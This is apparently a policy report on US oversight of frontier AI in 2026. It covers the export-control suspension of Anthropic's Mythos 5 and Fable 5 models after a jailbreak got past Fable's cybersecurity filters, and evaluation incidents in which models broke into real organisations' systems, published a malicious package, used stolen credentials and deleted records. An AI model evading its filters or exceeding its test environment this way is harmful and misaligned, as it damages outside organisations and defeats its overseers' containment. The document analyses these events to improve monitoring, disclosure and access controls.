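The selection of trusted partners was also unclear. Officials had not told companies whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about the programme. A company might want to join for its security, but also to see a new model before its competitors do, and the second motive makes published criteria more important.

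#### The dispute over secrecy

The White House official defended the decision by saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A commentator in Semafor's *View* offered a better defence, arguing that the reviews are valuable mainly because they give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide.

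De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government should publish its thresholds but may keep its tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They specify which encryption key lengths or chip speeds need a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. Her argument is persuasive. Although a developer could conceivably train a model to stay just below a published threshold, developers can't plan for rules without knowing whether the rules apply to them.

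Secrecy also affects competition. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies outside the meeting would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

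*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. This is a practical problem for evaluators and labelling firms, which can't prepare for security rules they haven't read. A developer can pass a rule on to these suppliers only if it can put the rule in a contract.

### The ban on foreign users

The administration had worried about foreign access to Mythos before it turned to export law. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials grew concerned after Anthropic gave access to a South Korean telecommunications company. They considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. The government thus influenced the choice of a trusted partner without a published rule or formal order. Duncan doesn't report what worried officials about the company,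 so it is hard to judge whether they were right.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Because both versions had the same underlying model, Fable's safety depended heavily on those filters.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the concern to the Treasury Secretary. No contractor had leaked anything, but Fable was on public sale, and the fear was that ordinary customers could get past its filters.

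At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that particular exports need a licence, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

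#### Why American customers lost access too

The letter did not require a licence for Americans in the United States, but the ban covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address may suggest where a customer is, but not their nationality.

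Even a good check would have let some foreigners through. Suppose 100 million of a model's users were foreign and a check wrongly passed 0.1% of them:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 people

Each of them could have put Anthropic in breach of the letter. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers.

| From | What the government required | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
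|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No licence | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | A licence for foreign users of either model | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No licence for Mythos 5 at approved organisations; Fable 5 unchanged | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored access | No customers |
| 1 July | No licence for either model, after a decision on 30 June | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | Customers worldwide |

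Reports in early 2026 that people had used false accounts to copy models' outputs had already led to proposals for identity checks. This kind of copying, called distillation, trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials had become more vocal about Chinese companies' use of it. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Identity checks would make it more expensive to open thousands of false accounts, though developers would then hold identity documents that intruders might steal. The checks would do much less to stop a contractor from passing under their own name and then lending the login to a friend. Nationality is a poor guide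 to that risk, since an American can lend a login as easily as anyone else.

### How the ban ended

Anthropic's executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, spent the next two weeks in talks with Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at organisations listed in an annex. The letter also exempted those organisations' "foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate.

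The quoted exemption doesn't mention contractors. A bank on the list could have let a Canadian employee use Mythos 5, but would have needed legal advice before giving a Canadian from an outside security firm the same access. This was the only time in the episode that the government's rules clearly distinguished between kinds of worker. They did so by nationality and employment, regardless of whether the worker needed the model.

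On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

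- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the government, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

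Of the four commitments, the promise to notify the government is the most relevant to leaks. If another group used a restricted model through a contractor, Anthropic might consider this a pattern of misuse and tell officials, even if nobody had stolen weights or been injured. But the commitment has no deadline, and Anthropic decides which patterns are significant. None of the four mentions contractors or vendors.

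Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The filter made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers who had done nothing wrong.

The government continued to influence who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic initially restored access only to US organisations that the government had approved. It was still coordinating with officials about adding other domestic and foreign partners, although no export rule then required this coordination.

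### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed public analysis of the June letter, identifies two legal authorities that Lutnick cited. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

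Mayer Brown doubts that these provisions support what Lutnick did. One problem is whether a model counts as "technology". The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't identify what Mythos and Fable were necessary for. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule had avoided the question by covering model weights.

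The larger problem is that customers never received the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website in June. A customer who queries Fable through an endpoint seems to be in the same position as a customer of any other online software.

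The government could reply that a jailbroken model might return working attack code the customer didn't have before, whereas a cloud accounting program returns the customer's own figures. Mayer Brown considers it possible that Commerce was targeting these outputs and not claiming power over AI models generally. That argument could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is weaker support for a ban on every use of Fable, including harmless ones such as help with a cover letter.

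The letter's geographical scope is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

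If courts accepted the letter's reasoning, federal law could cover some of the unauthorised use that the state AI laws miss. A contractor who lent a restricted model's login to a friend in London might have caused an unlicensed export, even if the friend only used the model to build websites. Lending the same login to a friend in Chicago would not be an export, so whether export law applied would have little to do with how dangerous the leak was.

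#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the court to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. The complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

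Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. No ruling appears to be public, and the government could argue that the withdrawal left the court nothing to decide. It therefore remains unclear whether Commerce can restrict remote use of a model, and the department could try to do so again.

### The case for and against the intervention

The government never published a full explanation. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said no interagency review had preceded the letter and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Anonymous sources have suggested that officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak, but nobody has confirmed this.

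The government still has a reasonable case for acting. In April, Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. Two months later it sold the public similar technology behind filters, and a major partner found a way around some of them. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". A short suspension also does far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid, because a developer can reopen an endpoint after closing it.

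Anthropic replied that the jailbreak hadn't unlocked any unusual abilities. Its tests found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, the ban didn't keep the reported abilities from anyone, because a foreign attacker could use another model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new frontier releases, since none can prevent every jailbreak.

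Criticism came from both parties. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what analysis had preceded the restrictions and whether other companies should expect the same. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) called the action "a significant new application of export control authorities". Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" and noted that the administration also wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China.

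Some critics suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on military use of its models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned before the export letter that joint selection of trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without published criteria.

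OpenAI's experience suggests that the effect went beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Both the Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result de facto licensing.

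Many of these critics mainly object that one official could cut off a product used worldwide without publishing his reasons. They don't object to the government having such a power. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Bills for mandatory review address part of the same problem.

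On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed another voluntary White House arrangement, a one-page accord that promises internal controls, an internal team to check them and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the accord a lighter approach than the June order. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, which would be by 1 February 2027.

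At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls in the White House's statement are meant to stop models from unexpectedly accessing other people's systems. The statement sets no date for checking which people, including contractors, can access the models.

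## Failures at outside evaluators and the push for mandatory disclosure, July to December 2026

In late July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside evaluator, Irregular, had set up all of the tests, and the models reached those systems over an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. As in the Mythos case, where outsiders got into a restricted model, the failure began at a firm outside the developer, and the public learned part of the story only because journalists had found it.

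### What happened in Irregular's tests

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so their access should have been limited to the simulation.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found out. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

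- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company's web domain happened to match the name of Irregular's fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
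- An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, and stopped when it concluded that the organisation was real.

Anthropic considered the first case the most serious. A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September adds that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody noticed. In a later post, Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the event. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1% of the runs at random. The chance of picking at least one of the six would have been

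1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

The reviewer would have needed to read about 11% of the runs, or roughly 15,500, for an even chance of seeing one that contained the problem. The reviewer might still have missed it, because hacking is expected in the transcript of a hacking test.

The July search also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set it had not searched. It contained a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then ran the much wider search mentioned earlier, of about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

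The other three developers have published less. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the other company's internal environment. Google confirmed three incidents from May on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies and stopped each time it identified the company as real.

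Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that all of these disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. A single scenario may explain the matching name that appears in several developers' accounts, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The open connection is a better candidate for the common cause. Either way, one cause at the evaluator led to separate break-ins at several unrelated companies, and each of those companies needed to hear about its own break-in.

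### Who was responsible for the open connection

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said that neither company had known about the internet connection. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. According to the source, the tests typically had internet access. If so, Irregular's staff may not have found an open connection unusual, while Anthropic was writing prompts on the assumption that it was closed. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need the internet because real attackers use it.

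Irregular, which ran the network and chose the fictional company's name, clearly made mistakes. The firm normally checks such names against real companies and websites, but it missed this one, it says, because the domain was not widely known. It also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run the thousands of simulations in a round of testing, presumably because developers want to release their models.

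Anthropic also made mistakes. It told Claude in the prompts that there was no internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. It had the transcripts of the earliest incident for about seven months before reading them. Anthropic said that either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, or watched the logs during the tests.

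The developers seem to bear most of the responsibility. Only a developer can decide to give an outside firm an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and it can refuse until it has checked where the model will run. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But there is a case for assigning more of the responsibility to the supplier, because four developers relied on it and one careful check by the supplier would have protected all of them. The contracts, which might show who had promised to check what, don't appear to be public.

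A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggests that monitoring matters at least as much as blocking internet access. The institute gave the models internet access on purpose, but made the mistake of not telling them what they could and couldn't do online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations. The institute believes that the attempts failed and that nobody was harmed. The tests started on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute found the problem in three days, while Irregular and Anthropic took months.

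### How long each case stayed hidden

The Hugging Face incident belongs in the same comparison, although OpenAI ran that test itself. OpenAI's models took test solutions from Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and told the public, all without knowing who was responsible.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how slowly OpenAI realised that it had caused the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company about it the same day. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

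| Case | When it happened | When the developer or evaluator found out | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents at Irregular | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By September | September |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | No date given | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
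| Meta, at Irregular | No date given | Late July | No date given | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google, three incidents at Irregular | May 2026 | Late July | No date given | 18 September, after questions from a newspaper |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | With GitHub's help, by 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 9–13 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |

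Most of the delay in disclosing the incidents came before anyone knew about them. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident and published it six days later, so a strict reporting deadline could have saved only a few days. Google was the exception, because it learned of its incidents in late July and said nothing in public for about seven weeks. A disclosure rule would have shortened that delay considerably.

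After finding the problem, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. No law specific to evaluators required Irregular to tell OpenAI. If it had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the other three developers might have found their own incidents much later or not at all.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases and concluded that the affected companies in both had failed to identify the activity. This is true of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach, but Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI explained it. The firm is also right on the broader point that the company that caused the harm had the best records of it and didn't read them until something else prompted it to.

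Early warnings also led to no action. According to Casar (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without permission in late May, more than a month before the attack, but nobody escalated it as important. OpenAI hired METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the incident independently. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report was detailed, but the May warning fell outside the period it covered.

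### What authorities did with the powers they had

#### Congress and the states

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other members of the House wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked 17 numbered questions and requested that Anthropic publish its logs (Casar, 2026). On third-party security, they asked whether Anthropic had verified Irregular's environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review Irregular's monitoring. They also asked which internal rules governed when the company must tell affected people, the police or the government.

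Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient, saying that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions and had released no logs. He wrote that the company had not explained its rules for reporting incidents or said whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

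Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident later that month. It had found the incident in August, but its account doesn't give the day, so it is unclear whether the company already knew when it answered Casar. Its post of 31 August discussed the July incidents at length but did not mention a fourth, though it may have had an innocent reason, such as giving the victims time to secure their systems. The September assessment answered one of Casar's better questions, which was how Anthropic could know what its models believed from reading their written reasoning alone. Anthropic reran parts of the tests, examined the models' internal signals and withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now thought that its models had also been reckless, and biased towards believing that real systems were simulated.

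The letters seem to have had some effect, since Anthropic eventually published some of the information requested in them. Casar couldn't force the company to release the rest, because individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer without a committee that has subpoena power.

State attorneys general have more leverage because they can investigate and sue. Pardesi and Dey report that a group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all documents that might be relevant to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it would take the request seriously. The request matters because the developer's records are almost the only evidence in these cases, and a company that deletes old transcripts on schedule could destroy that evidence by accident.

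#### Federal regulators and prosecutors

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The agency's powers over deceptive practices would matter most if a developer had told customers, without checking, that it tested its models in sealed environments.

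Nobody appears to have been prosecuted. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris Worm, a program that spread much further than the student who released it in 1988 had planned. He also said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

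The comparison is useful, but the student meant his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff meant theirs to stay inside a test. Criminal law is poorly suited to such accidents, however serious, because a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended the access. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent would also be hard to show in Irregular's case, because its staff didn't know that the connection was open.

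#### Britain and Australia

Data-protection law applies whether or not anyone meant harm. Companies in Britain have the same 72-hour duty to report breaches as those in the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces it. If the rows Claude reached had held personal data about people in Britain, that duty would have fallen mainly on the hacked company, as the holder of the data. But the company hadn't noticed the intrusion and couldn't have reported it before hearing from Anthropic.

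Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI after a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2026). His answer concerned OpenAI's own training and didn't address what happens on an outside evaluator's machines. But it was specific enough for legislators to check later, unlike most of the written exchanges in Washington.

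### What the developers and Irregular changed

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the time it published its post of 31 August, it had resumed them, including those at outside firms. It had also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation.
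- Before a test begins, the evaluator checks whether the model can get out of the environment, and whether the task has a solution inside it.
- The prompt spells out which systems the model may touch, as an instruction.
- Monitoring runs throughout, alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes beyond its limits.

These measures match the failures closely. The first would probably have prevented the July incidents, and Anthropic believes this too. Its September assessment describes the measures as requirements for partners, which is firmer than asking for a commitment.

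The published list, however, doesn't require evaluators to tell Anthropic about incidents, and it doesn't mention evaluators' own suppliers. It covers what models can reach but not people's access to the models, so an evaluator could follow every item and still let a former employee keep a working login. Anthropic may deal with these matters in its contracts, and it was preparing separate practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

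Anthropic acknowledged that the problem had survived because its company-wide security effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The effort, under way since April, had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. The omission is understandable because Anthropic had the least visibility into the outside firms, but the Mythos access in April had already shown that an outside firm could be the weak point.

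OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access and handles incident notices. The review of incident notices could cover what Anthropic's list leaves out, depending on what OpenAI decides. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also lists a more centralised incident-response process among its planned changes, which is a sensible response to the warning in May that had led to no action.

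Irregular said it would document each test's assumptions with its customers, recheck fictional names before every run, review more of the models' actions by hand, and set up an internal team to challenge its ideas about containment. It also promised a white paper on good practice. The firm believes, probably correctly, that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, which makes the failure look worse.

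#### The pledge of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is one example of how such access might work. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This is much broader than the single week OpenAI set for its reviewers, so an evaluator would be better able to find a missed warning.

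An embedded evaluator would also work largely on the developer's systems, so developers might need to share fewer unreleased models outside the company. But the pledge won't replace firms like Irregular, which build a wider variety of specialised tests than developers say they could produce themselves. It also gives more outsiders deep access, and a developer would need the same access controls for them as for any contractor.

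### The rules proposed after the incidents

The laws in force would have made little difference. California's SB 53 generally requires a report only after a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. If the EU's AI Act covers tests of unreleased models at all, the five-day deadline in its Code of Practice would have required Anthropic to report the three incidents it had found by 24 July no later than 29 July, a day before it told the public.

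All four developers with incidents at Irregular signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, along with Nvidia and xAI, but Irregular did not. The accord's controls are aimed at this kind of incident, though it has no known deadline for reporting their failures.

OpenAI asked Congress in September to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face incident. It might not cover any of the incidents at Irregular, because the connection was already open and the models had no control to circumvent. It would also miss a case like Mythos, in which a person got past the controls.

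| Proposal | What sets it off | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Would it have covered the Irregular incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No incident trigger; companies promise controls and audits | Auditor hired by the end of 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary, with six signatories | It aims to prevent them, but doesn't clearly require anyone to report them |
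| OpenAI's request to Congress | A model circumvents security controls | "Prompt" written notice | A company's proposal | Probably not |
| S. 5601, the Banks–Gillibrand bill | A known or suspected incident that materially affects a model's security, at large Pentagon AI suppliers | 72 hours if there is an acute risk to national security | Sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee | Doubtful, since the harm was to other companies' systems |

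Other proposals under discussion by December included the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act, a Senate draft, a bill drafted by Anthropic, and California's recommendations of 18 November.

The wording of the trigger matters more than the length of the deadline. A rule triggered by injury would have missed all of the incidents at Irregular, and one triggered by a model's escape might have too. A rule triggered by a model's unauthorised access to someone else's system would have covered all of them, however the model gained access. To cover the Mythos access as well, the rule would have to include people's unauthorised use of a restricted model.

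A rule should also specify who must notify whom. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with AI providers and evaluation firms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment. Such a requirement could work well between Anthropic and Irregular, but it would not help a company that an AI model attacks because the company's name resembles a fictional one. That company is unlikely to have an agreement with either of them, so only a law can give it a right to be told.

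### Objections to compulsory disclosure

ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google said its incidents didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. The comparison is weak because the three companies Gemini hacked hadn't invited outsiders to look for flaws. Google did tell those companies and federal authorities, which met the most urgent need. But other developers and their evaluators could also have learned from the case, and Google alone decided that they didn't need to.

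Publication can also hurt the victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, and a company needs time to fix a newly discovered vulnerability before it becomes public. This is a good reason to delay a public account or leave out names and technical details, but not to keep the matter from regulators, since the EU and the three American states with reporting laws already allow them to hold reports in confidence. Casar gave too little weight to the risk to victims in demanding the immediate release of the logs.

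Another objection is that fast reports are often wrong. In its July account, Anthropic miscounted the incidents and, by its own later judgement, claimed too much about what its models had believed. It blamed this partly on its wish to publish quickly. But if it had waited until September, the victims and the other developers would have had to wait too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that revising a report is not a failure as long as the company dates its corrections and makes them openly. A law can allow for this by requiring a short first notice and a fuller report later.

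Regulators could also receive too many trivial reports to handle. Anthropic checked its own test environments and found various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. Requiring reports only of unauthorised access to an outsider's system would exclude these and still catch the cases that mattered. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of that severity.

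The most difficult objection is that a duty to report what a company knows may encourage it not to look. Anthropic voluntarily searched its records, found break-ins that the victims had missed, and got hostile letters from Congress and weeks of bad press for it. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose and no deadline to meet. The Next Web points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about a break-in, and that finding out can be expensive.

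One response is to require developers to search for failures as well as disclose them. A law could make them keep records of high-risk tests, including tests at outside firms, for a fixed period and review them by a set date. It could also treat a company that finds and reports its own failure more leniently than one whose failure a journalist uncovers. Cost is an obstacle for smaller developers, and The Next Web doubts that many companies could repeat a search on Anthropic's scale. But they might not need to, since the search that found the first three incidents covered 141,006 runs and took about a day.

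## How policy could prevent leaks through contractors

Searching old records finds a leak only after it has happened. To prevent leaks, a developer has to limit who has access, what each login can reach and how long it stays active. The AI laws leave developers to agree on these limits with their suppliers, but defence contracting, banking and classified work have had rules on access for years.

The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of those rules. The group that gained access reportedly relied on one contractor's permission, used the model for two weeks, and was discovered through a journalist. A good rule might have prevented the access, shortened it or led to its discovery sooner.

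### Flow-down clauses and certification in defence contracting

The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as engineering drawings. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, governs how they protect it. Under the current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a contractor must:

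- follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for companies that hold such information
- report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it
- keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine them
- put the same clause, unaltered, into every subcontract that involves the protected information

The last duty makes this a flow-down clause. The duty to copy the text is itself copied, so the rules apply to every firm in the chain that handles the information.

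The reporting duty is much broader than the one in the state AI laws. It covers "potentially adverse" effects on a system or its information, even if nobody is hurt. If a worker lent a login to a friend who could then have seen protected files, that would probably be a reportable incident.

An AI version of the defence rule should require subcontractors to report to the developer as well as the government. A defence subcontractor reports directly to the government and has to give its own customer only the report's number. That makes sense when the government owns the information, but only the developer or its cloud host can close an account on a frontier model.

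#### Why the department added certification

For years the Defense Department mostly took contractors' word that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that companies did not follow the rules consistently, according to GAO. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten companies are a small sample, but chance probably doesn't explain why all of them failed.

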